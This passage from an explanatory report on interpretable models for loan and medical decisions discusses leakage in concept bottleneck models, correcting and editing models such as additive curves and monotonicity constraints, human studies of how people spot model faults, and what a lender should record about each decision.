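Suppose the lender trains its letter model jointly. The employer's address appears on the letter, so the model can learn the northern district's higher default rate without a concept for the district. It might give permanent contracts a value of 0.95 in most of the country and 0.70 in the north. Both round to "yes", so the model would have perfect accuracy on that concept. But with a weight of −1.5, the difference adds 0.375 to a northern applicant's log-odds, nearly as much as the 0.4 that the district's curve added in the additive model.

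This is called *leakage*, which means that a concept value carries information beyond what its name covers. Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a loan officer checks the northern letter, agrees that the contract is permanent and sets the value to 1, the applicant's log-odds fall by 0.45, even though the officer found no error.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover. Training therefore rewards the model for encoding signs of spread in the value for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade then also overwrites that information.

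High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule this out. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined the same kinds of X-rays and bird photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that accurate concept predictors may rely on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. Parisini and colleagues also trained two models on artificial data, and both got over 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the final answers right. They then gave each model the true concepts and compared it with a predictor trained directly on those concepts. One model matched the predictor, and the other fell 30 percentage points short.

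They proposed two measures of leakage. *Concept-task leakage* compares how much the model's value for a concept reveals about the outcome with how much the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is before the letter is read. $I$ is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the true contract status removes 10% of the uncertainty about default and the model's value for it removes 16%, the leakage is 0.06. *Interconcept leakage* applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It occurs, for example, when the model's value for "permanent contract" gives more information about length of employment than the true contract status does. Across eight datasets, models with more concept-task leakage tended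 to do worse after corrections, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage more simply, as the amount by which the model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If perfect knowledge of the three concepts would predict 80% of defaults correctly and the model predicts 86%, the extra 6 points must come from other information. But this measure can miss leakage in a model with mediocre accuracy, and outside artificial data, people can only estimate the best achievable accuracy.

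Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial data to avoid such problems. Their models sort cartoon robots into two types from concepts such as head shape, and the researchers know the true rule because they wrote it. They measured leakage in four kinds of model:

| Model | How it handles a concept | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
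| Standard | A single number | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | A list of numbers | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | A range of possible values | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | Learns concepts and robot types from one encoding of the image | 0.002 | 0.000 |

In the standard model, the average concept removes about 5% more of the uncertainty about the outcome than it should. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. The energy-based model's near-zero scores are also misleading. Until somebody corrects a concept, that model predicts the type from the image rather than from the concepts, so extra information doesn't have to leak through them. A lender that chose a model by these two measures alone could choose the one that uses its concepts least.

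The surest way to prevent leakage is to round each value to 0 or 1 before the second part sees it, and to train the two parts independently. The northern letter's 0.70 and the others' 0.95 then both become 1. However, rounding also removes information about how uncertain the model is when a letter is badly scanned, and the model loses any accuracy it gained from the leak.

### Does leakage matter if the predictions improve?

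Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage results from the usual training method. Training requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not prevent it from containing other information, so in principle a unit could encode the entire letter.

One test used artificial pictures of a coloured object in a room, and the task was to name the object's shape. The colours of the floor and walls and the viewing angle had no bearing on the task and were left off the concept list. Knowing a standard bottleneck model's internal values still removed 18% of the uncertainty about the colours and 21% of the uncertainty about the angle.

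On a second artificial dataset, the standard model classified 99.9% of the shapes correctly. Two variants with a stricter bottleneck classified only 24% correctly, because the listed concepts contain little information about shape. If 24% is close to the best accuracy possible from those concepts, about 76 percentage points of the standard model's accuracy were leakage by Kalampalikis and colleagues' definition.

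Almudévar and colleagues' remedy adds a third penalty to training. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, which leaves the unit little room to carry other information. On the artificial pictures, the strongest setting removed the unlisted information, but accuracy on the second dataset fell to 25%. The penalty achieved less on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, the model still removed 17.6% of the uncertainty about unlisted attributes, down from 18.5%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

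Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The evidence comes from bird models with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a *hybrid* model, which added 500 unlabelled values to the concepts, identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the hybrid with an extra penalty for mistakes that remain after every concept is set to its true value, which teaches it to respond to corrections.

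By the usual tests, the hybrid seemed just as interpretable. It predicted the concepts about equally well, and its accuracy rose when it received corrections. For each species, the hybrid and the independent model shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted internal values, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different random starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear which definition of interpretability implies that leakage makes a model with an incomplete list of concepts worse, and that most complaints about such leakage are therefore unfalsifiable.

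That is a good argument for the hybrid's usefulness, but a weaker one about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the real bird, or the real default, with explaining the model's decision. A model without leakage can't fully account for the bird or the default, but it calculates its decision from the listed values, and an auditor can check every step. The hybrid's decision also depends on 500 unnamed values. Even if none of them ranks among the five largest, together they account for much of the 26-point gain. An applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan is asking about the model's decision, and the hybrid's concepts can explain only part of it.

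The reply does show that leakage need not make corrections useless. It sets out two conditions for *benign leakage*: the extra values hold everything relevant that the concepts lack, and information about each concept sits in the part of the model that a correction changes. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026) that these conditions are not enough. Corrections can still increase the average error by any amount when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely.

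They were mainly concerned with people who correct some concepts but not all. The lender's letter shows how partial correction can go wrong even without leakage. Suppose the value for "over two years in the job" was also wrong, because the applicant started last spring. If the officer fixes only that value, the predicted risk rises from 55% to 67%. Fixing both mistakes lowers it to 34%. If the applicant would have repaid, fixing only the job value makes the prediction worse, even though the correction is accurate.

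Verghese and colleagues tested whether correcting concepts can make a model do worse on average over many cases. They trained hybrid bird models on sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Models with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra penalty did slightly better once all 50 concepts were correct, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the model did worse, on average, than with no corrections. The researchers suspect that the model learns to rely on particular combinations of concept values and unnamed values, which a correction breaks up. Adding a further penalty for corrections that make the model do worse reduced that share to 51.4%.

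The harm was usually small, and all three versions identified about 78% of the birds before any corrections. But a loan officer will check one or two concepts, not fifty, so a lender should test its model with the corrections its staff actually make. A model that does well when every concept is corrected may do poorly when only a few are.

### Who labels the concepts?

Someone has to answer every concept question for every training example. With 20,000 old letters, three concepts and a minute per answer, the lender needs 1,000 hours of work, or 10,000 hours with thirty concepts. The full version of the bird dataset has 312 attributes and about 3.7 million labels. Few such datasets exist, and Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed used the bird dataset.

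Koh and colleagues were more hopeful about medicine, where a doctor already looks at each X-ray and can note a few concepts with little extra work. If the concepts are good, the model may also need fewer training examples.

The cheap alternative is to have other models choose the concepts, label them, or both. Skirzyński and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, to write lists of concepts, and CLIP, which scores how well a phrase matches an image, to label them. They then gave each bottleneck model the true values of its concepts. The label-free models in the table took their labels from CLIP.

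| Data and concepts | Accuracy before corrections | After correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, concepts from the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Robots, concepts that people would list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Robots, the same list with CLIP's labels | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Robots, Gemini's concepts | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Skin lesions, clinicians' labels | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
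| 25 bird species, human labels | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species, label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird results, from a single training run, are the most worrying. The label-free model loses nearly half its accuracy when its concept values are replaced with the correct ones. Anyone who compared only accuracy would still choose it, at 84.8%, over the model with human labels, at 39.6%.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the robot corrections using the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, like the loan officer who confirms that a contract is permanent. This changed nothing for the standard model with human-chosen concepts. With Gemini's concepts, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, the same drop as when the model received the true answers. That model had been relying on the exact decimals rather than the yes or no that a person would read. The test needs no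 true labels for the concepts and no information theory, so an auditor could run it on almost any bottleneck model.

People may also fail to think of an important concept. In the second row of the table, the list included only the foot shapes that appeared in the training data, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. Correcting every concept on the list couldn't supply the missing ones, and the model stayed about two points below an ordinary network, which got 88% right.

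Automating the corrections didn't work well either. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, as did a simulated human expert. The expert's answers produced 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%, because the model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Newer models may well do better, but a lender would still have to measure their errors separately for each concept, because the problem here didn't show up in the average accuracy.

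### Language models that decide through concepts

The lender may not need to train a concept detector to read an employer's letter. Skirzyński and colleagues describe *typed decision models*, in which a language model answers fixed questions about a document by choosing from set options, and a rule written by a developer turns the answers into a decision. Such a model is a concept bottleneck whose concepts are the questions. If only the chosen options reach the rule, no extra information can leak through decimal scores. The lender still needs people to label a sample of letters to find out how often the answers are wrong.

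Identifying concepts first and then applying a rule to them works best when people already know the rule. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on images of completed Sudoku puzzles, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are. Each model had to be 99% accurate on the puzzles it decided and pass the rest to a person. An ordinary network decided only 2.6% of the puzzles, while a standard concept model decided 79.8%. With blurrier images, the concept model's accuracy on single concepts fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, and it decided only 58.8% of the puzzles, because one misread row can make the whole result wrong. The researchers expect similar gains in checking official forms, where many conditions must also hold at once. Predicting who will repay a loan is harder because nobody knows the true rule.

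Other developers build the concepts into the language model itself. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has a layer with 33,732 medical concepts. It calculates a value for each concept as it runs, and users can replace those values with their own. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, and concluded that methods which act on a model's internals could not correct its errors, even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. If that holds more widely, a system could store the right concept and still give the wrong answer, and a person could not correct the answer by changing that concept.

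*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a direction, a list of numbers $e_c$, for each concept $c$. Users can *steer* the model by adding that direction to its internal state $h$ in the later layers:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, e_c$$

A positive $\gamma$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The model uses these directions to make its predictions, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards from its stored activations. But during training the model also learns concepts that nobody labelled. Until somebody works out what these mean, they pose the same problem for explanation as the hybrid's 500 unnamed values.

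Steering is also a looser test than correcting a fact. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) evaluates steering with 100 broad topics such as "religion", "space" and "war". The model continues 30 openings from news stories while the researchers strengthen one topic, and another language model scores how far the text moved towards that topic and how fluent it remained. A high score would show that the concept influences what the model writes, but a lender needs to know whether changing "permanent contract" from no to yes changes the decision by the right amount and affects nothing else.

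## How does the choice of method affect what people can control?

*Controllability* here means how far people can constrain what a model learns, correct a particular fault afterwards without retraining, and step in while the model is in use. A loan officer who changes "permanent contract" from no to yes corrects one decision, but the model will make the same error on the next letter with the same wording unless someone changes the model.

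The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the word differently. Their technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, either an authorised person or another external agent, intervene in a system's functioning. The system has to show the controller its state and accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Much of the document concerns the *transfer of control*, the handover of switches or functions from one controller to another, including how long it takes and what side effects it has.

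For the lender, that would mostly cover how an application reaches an officer, what the officer sees, and how quickly the officer can stop a refusal. A system could meet both conditions even if nobody knew how to repair its model. ISO/IEC even suggests that controllability can matter for systems whose techniques don't allow full explanation. Repairing a model is closer to what Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, call intelligibility. Their definition requires that people can predict how changing a feature changes the output and can reliably modify that response.

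### Fixing the direction of an effect in advance

The lender knows before training that an extra late payment should never make an applicant look safer, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Few past borrowers had exactly three late payments, and if those few happened to repay, the model may give three a lower risk than two. An applicant with two could then lower their risk score by missing another payment. A *monotonicity constraint* prevents this by requiring that the risk score never fall as late payments increase, provided all other features stay the same.

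In boosted trees, the training algorithm can enforce the constraint at each split. Suppose it considers separating borrowers with at most one late payment from those with more, and the best corrections for the two groups are −0.1 and +0.3. The algorithm can use this split because the second correction is higher, and would discard it if the order were reversed. Later splits on income could still reverse the order, so a common method also sets a limit at the midpoint, +0.1. Every value on the first branch must stay at or below the limit, and every value on the second at or above it. No tree's output then falls as late payments rise, so the sum of the trees can't fall either.

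A *lattice* model stores scores in a look-up table and interpolates between them. Let $a$ be the number of late payments and $b$ the debt ratio, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The smallest table has four corners, and the score is a blend of their values:

$$f(a,b) = (1-a)(1-b)\,\theta_{00} + a(1-b)\,\theta_{10} + (1-a)b\,\theta_{01} + ab\,\theta_{11}$$

As $a$ increases, the slope of the score is

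$$(1-b)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + b(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$$

This can't be negative if $\theta_{10} \geq \theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11} \geq \theta_{01}$. These two inequalities between stored numbers therefore guarantee the direction everywhere in the table.

Lattices are difficult to scale because a table with two values per feature has 1,024 corners for ten features and over a million for twenty. Early lattices had only two to four features; one used a 17 × 17 × 17 table to model a colour printer. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) added monotonicity to lattice training, a learned curve that rescales each feature before it enters the lattice, and methods for larger problems.

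Monotonicity constraints seem to reduce accuracy only slightly in lending models. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested them on several datasets with boosted trees that predict credit default. The loss of accuracy was modest and often negligible when people had chosen the constraints well.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), which studies credit scoring on synthetic data, considers a monotonicity constraint generally protective, because a borrower can't lose points for reducing their exposure. But it warns that the constraint governs only the direction of each effect, so the score can still be less accurate for some groups or affect them unequally. For example, the constraint can't be applied to the lender's district feature, because districts have no natural order, so the 0.4 that the model adds for the northern district would remain.

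The constraint also doesn't limit the size of an effect, and it holds only while everything else stays the same. An applicant who pays off an old credit card and closes the account reduces their debt but may also shorten their credit history. A model that is monotone in both features can still raise this applicant's predicted risk.

### What each method allows

The simplest method in the table below is a *scoring rule*, a short list of conditions that are each worth a whole number of points, such as two points for each late payment. The last column applies only if the lender lets an officer see the case before the decision takes effect.

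| Method | Constrain what it learns | Correct a fault without retraining | Step in on one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | People can set the sign and size of every item | Change one item's points | Redo the sum by hand, fix an input or overrule |
| Additive model | Monotone curves; a choice of which pairs to allow | Redraw part of one curve | See every contribution, fix an input or overrule |
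| Boosted trees | Monotone effects; limits on which features combine | Difficult, because one effect is spread over many trees | Fix an input or overrule, with a separate explanation of the score |
| Neural network | Possible with special designs, if the inputs have a meaning | No dependable method | Fix an input or overrule; change a concept if the model has a bottleneck |

The methods differ least in the last column, because an officer can overrule any of them, and most in how people can correct faults. With any method, the lender can add a rule after the model, such as "send everyone with a new job to an officer", but that works around the fault without fixing it.

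The entry for neural networks is based on *Interpretability without actionability*, which describes failed attempts to correct language models by changing their internal computations. The models had missed patients who needed urgent care. The methods included changing concept values and pushing the model's internal state in a direction associated with truthful answers. Engineers can retrain a network, but then they have to recheck everything it did correctly before.

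### The model that thought asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a fault that people could see and remove. It comes from a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Given one patient who died and one who survived, they correctly picked the one who died 86% of the time on one dataset. Logistic regression, which adds up fixed weights to get the log-odds, was right 77% of the time. The team was also testing a less accurate method that learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

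The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might therefore have sent patients with asthma home, even though their low death rate depended on being admitted.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma feature or without the asthmatic patients. But they had discovered the pattern only because another method happened to produce readable rules, and they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers decided not to use the networks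 on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features, and slightly outperformed the other methods they compared. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, an effect the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate before editing those terms.

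The heart rate curve exposed a different problem. It was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where no patient had a recorded value. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated heart rates in that range as normal and entered them as zero.

An expert can remove the asthma term in one step by setting it to zero for everybody. Since each term averages zero, this doesn't change the average log-odds. The expert can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

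Setting the asthma term to zero may still be wrong, because it treats asthma as irrelevant and doctors believe asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and that an asthma term of −0.4 lowers the risk to 7%. Deleting the term returns the prediction to 10%. If asthma without prompt treatment really adds 0.8, the correct risk is 20%, twice what the edited model predicts.

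The 0.8 is hard to estimate from the data because so many of the asthmatic patients received intensive care, and doctors can't ethically withhold that care to see what would happen without it. A monotonicity constraint wouldn't produce the 0.8 either. If the data linked asthma to lower risk and the constraint forbade the model from learning that, training would most likely leave the asthma term at zero.

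Other terms may need to change too. Asthma overlaps with chronic lung disease, so if engineers drop the asthma feature and retrain the model, the lung-disease term may understate the risk instead. Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. That feature might then account for the benefit of care, and the asthma term might raise the predicted risk. This would work only if the hospital had recorded the relevant care.

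The model predicts who dies after the treatment they received, but the hospital needs to know who would die if sent home. Any feature that influenced treatment could be misleading in the same way. Testing on held-out patients won't reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care. A correct repair could make the model look less accurate on this test.

### Redrawing curves and recording why

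*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes *GAM Changer*, a tool that lets doctors and data scientists make such repairs to a generalised additive model (GAM) without writing code. The user selects part of one feature's curve and can drag it, draw a straight line across it, level it with its neighbours or set it to zero.

Another button makes the selected part monotone with as little change as possible. Suppose the lender's curve gives +0.9 for two late payments and +0.7 for three, and the data contain 100 borrowers with two and 50 with three. The tool replaces both values with their weighted average:

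$$\frac{100 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 0.7}{150} \approx 0.83$$

After the edit, a third late payment no longer lowers the risk. But the edit also changes the score of the original applicant, who had two late payments, from +0.50 to +0.43. That applicant is still refused, but an edit like this could reverse the decision for someone closer to the threshold.

While the user edits, the tool recalculates accuracy for everybody, for the people affected, or for a chosen group such as women. It also shows which other features are unusual among the people affected. The tool records each edit in a history with a time, an identifier and an automatic description, and the user can add reasons. The user can undo any edit or return to an earlier version, but must confirm every edit before saving the model.

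Wang and colleagues used the tool with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. The predicted risk dropped so sharply after age 100 that the model rated these patients like people about 30 years younger. Very few patients were that old, and the physician worried about denying them care, so the team gave them the same age-related risk as slightly younger patients. The tool showed that this edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000, disproportionately women, and added two false alarms. The team also set the asthma term to zero, which they called a conservative edit that might need further adjustment.

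*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, notes that XGBoost and a random forest had learned the same drop in risk after age 100. The drop was harder to find in those models because they have no age curve to look at.

Some edits reflect preferences as well as medical knowledge. In a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a physician raised the predicted risk for extremely low blood pressure, even though most such readings were probably measurement errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. The same reasoning would favour lowering the predicted risk in prostate cancer screening, where Wang and colleagues consider false alarms the greater danger.

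### Do people notice the faults?

An editable curve helps only if somebody notices that it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments that tested something close to this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the number of features also varied between two and eight. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

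A model that priced apartments added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment (1,250 people) and the second (750), people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see inside the model, even though the weights should have let them work out why it was too high. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights were no better at following the model, although those who saw the two-feature version were better at predicting its output.

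In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimate before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, except among those who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

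The participants were members of the public working for a flat fee, not loan officers, but the findings suggest that a lender could take two inexpensive precautions. It could ask the officer for a judgement before showing the score, and it could flag applications that differ from most of the training data. The researchers used the visible weights to identify which apartments the model would get wrong. A readable model may therefore help people find its faults, even if it hinders those who have many cases to get through.

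Professionals examining a model also missed a lot. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether people have high incomes, with six common problems to discover, most of them planted in the data. Six participants used an additive model's curves, and the other five used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for an opaque model's prediction among its features. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems.

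In one of them, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as badly written software might do with missing values. This produced a conspicuous spike at 38, but only four people questioned it. One participant who saw it on the additive model's curve said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately, and with less effort, than those who saw SHAP's charts. Some participants got charts with the feature names switched, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This made them less confident in the model, especially if they were using the additive one. But it didn't significantly reduce their willingness to deploy it, and across all the groups only 18% rated the model as not ready.

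A more recent experiment had somewhat better results. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine on too little data, so it learned implausible patterns, such as more bicycle rentals in high winds. They showed its curves to 42 people with decision-making jobs, who practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each one. On new cases, the participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked which part of a curve was most wrong, they chose correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model was no more useful than a page of written answers.

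So people could improve on a faulty model without finding most of its faults. Even this modest improvement may not be due to the curves, because no group worked without them, the researchers had told participants that the model was imperfect, and half the practice cases were ones it got badly wrong. Kruschel and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and plan to add a comparison with an opaque model.

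People may find it easier to check a concept than a curve. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied how experts and members of the public used concept bottleneck models. The public changed more concepts when the model was inaccurate, which suggests they noticed at least some mistakes. With accurate models, they mostly adjusted concepts rather than correcting errors. Experts split their changes almost evenly between the two and made fewer over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved.

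None of these studies quite reproduces the pneumonia case, in which people with medical knowledge looked at patterns from their own field and found a fault that nobody had planted. Readable models probably help most in such situations, but the evidence so far comes from a few well-documented cases rather than an experiment.

### Who checks the edits?

If people misread curves this often, they will also mistakenly change some that were right. Wang and colleagues heard this objection when seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model. One warned that anybody could add whatever relationship they wanted instead of letting the model learn from the data. Another thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected patterns.

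The participants' edits depended heavily on judgement. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as the debt-to-income ratio went from 0 to 3%, stayed level, and fell between 8% and 40%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of those five flattened it anyway. One argued that other features already covered inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another kept the rise but smoothed its bumps, and a fourth would have asked a finance expert first.

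Wang and colleagues make edits visible and reversible. One participant expected the edit history to help with the documentation that the company gives its auditors. An auditor could see that somebody had raised the score for people with no debt, read the reason, measure the effect on each group and restore the old curve. This makes edits easier to challenge, but they can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't guarantee that nobody will introduce bias or manipulate the model. The person who edits the model also writes the reason, and could describe a change as "smoothing noise" when the lender made it to refuse more people in one district.

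The alternatives to editing involve just as much judgement and may leave less evidence of it. Participants described removing features whose curves looked wrong, or training several models and keeping one that was accurate and had learned the expected trends. Those choices shape the final model as much as a redrawn curve does, but nobody could detect them by reading the model. On balance, the objection is a better reason to have a second person approve each edit, preferably somebody who knows the field and didn't build the model, than to avoid editing.

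An edited additive model still explains the decisions it makes after the edit exactly. The new curve can't explain a refusal made before the edit, so the lender also has to know which version of the model made each decision.

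## What should be recorded about each decision?

Suppose the lender edits its late-payments curve a month after refusing the applicant. The same application now gets log-odds of +0.43 instead of +0.50, and an auditor who sees only the new result can't tell that the lender based its refusal on a different one. A *decision record* is the data an organisation stores about one decision so that people can reconstruct and question it later. The lender has to create this record when it makes the decision, because the model, the threshold and the applicant's credit file may have changed by the time somebody complains.

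### The record of the refused loan

This is what a record with nine fields might contain for the applicant who earns 31,000. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs and their sources | Income 31,000 a year, from a payslip; debt repayments 13,020 a year and late payments on 20 November 2024 and 9 January 2026, from a credit agency's file of 2 November 2026 | Was the information correct, and if not, who supplied the mistake? |
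| Computed features | Income 31,000; debt-to-income ratio 0.42; two late payments in 24 months; no filled-in values | Did the software calculate the features correctly? |
| Versions | Model 7; feature software 3.1 | Which curves and formulas produced the score? |
| Score | Log-odds +0.50; probability of default 0.62 | How close was the applicant to approval? |
| Threshold | 0.50 since 5 October 2026; 0.65 before that | Would the lender have approved the same application in September? |
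| Rule applied | Refuse if the probability exceeds the threshold; no other rule triggered | Did the score decide the case, or did something else? |
| Human changes | None; loan officer 118 confirmed the refusal | Did somebody correct an input or overrule the model, and why? |
| Time | Scored on 3 November 2026 at 10:42; refused at 15:20 | What did the lender know when it decided? |
| Later outcome | Empty, because the lender made no loan | Was the prediction right? |

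The record should include both the raw inputs and the features, even though the software calculates the features from the inputs. The late payment of 20 November 2024 drops out of the 24-month window less than three weeks after the refusal, so an auditor who counts again in December 2026 will find one late payment. Without the stored count and the time of the decision, the auditor might conclude that the lender had miscounted. If the record held the count but not the dates of the late payments, nobody could discover a real miscount.

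The source of each input shows who has to correct it. If the credit agency wrongly reported the payment of 9 January and later removes the error, the applicant will see a clean entry and reasonably suspect the lender of making the mistake. The dated copy of the input shows that the lender used what the agency supplied.

The rule field matters because many decisions don't depend on the model alone. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than six months. If that rule had caused the refusal, the additive model's curves would still explain the applicant's score exactly, but the score would have played no part in the decision.

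For each change a person makes, the record should include the old value, the new value, who made the change, when and why. If a loan officer changes "permanent contract" from 0.10 to 1 and the record keeps only the final value, the model will appear to have read the employer's letter correctly, and nobody will learn that it misreads "of indefinite duration". The times can also show whether a person really decided. If officer 118 confirmed 90 refusals in the same minute, the lender would struggle to argue that these decisions were not solely automated. Whether a decision was solely automated affects the applicant's right to an explanation under the GDPR.

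Later outcomes are the hardest field to fill. Two years later, the lender can record whether an approved borrower repaid, but it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have. Any check of accuracy therefore leaves out refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain. The lender could ask the credit agency whether a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender, but that loan had different terms, and the answer would be more personal data to protect.

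### Records from before and after the decision

None of the nine fields records why the lender lowered its threshold in October. The reason is probably in the minutes of a meeting, if anyone kept them. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that an organisation should keep enough records of the whole process for others to assess it, a property they call *reviewability*. They think organisations often fail to keep such records simply because nobody realised they would matter.

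The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how a public body reached its decision rather than whether the result was right. For instance, officials must consider all the relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant. For an automated system, a reviewer can check much of this without understanding how the model works internally, by looking at the features the designers chose, the training data they used and what staff entered about the applicant.

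Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, and organisations need different records for each:

- *Commissioning* covers why the organisation wants the system, what risks it foresaw and what it agreed with suppliers. The lender would keep its reasons for automating loans and its contract with the credit agency.
- *Model building* covers where the training data came from, how engineers handled missing values, which methods they tried and how they tested the result.
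- *Decision-making* covers the individual decisions, but also staff training, what the officer saw on the screen and how the lender told the applicant.
- *Investigation* covers audits and what the organisation did about their findings, as well as what it disclosed, to whom and on what basis.

Records from the early stages can determine whether later questions can be answered. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a supplier owned the system and its intellectual property was protected. A public body that wants to avoid this has to secure access when it signs the contract.

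Model builders should also record what they meant by "fair". Cobbe and colleagues cite an American dispute over a tool that predicts reoffending. Critics found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were over twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. The tool could not satisfy both definitions, so somebody had to choose between them, and nobody can tell from a list of scores who chose or why.

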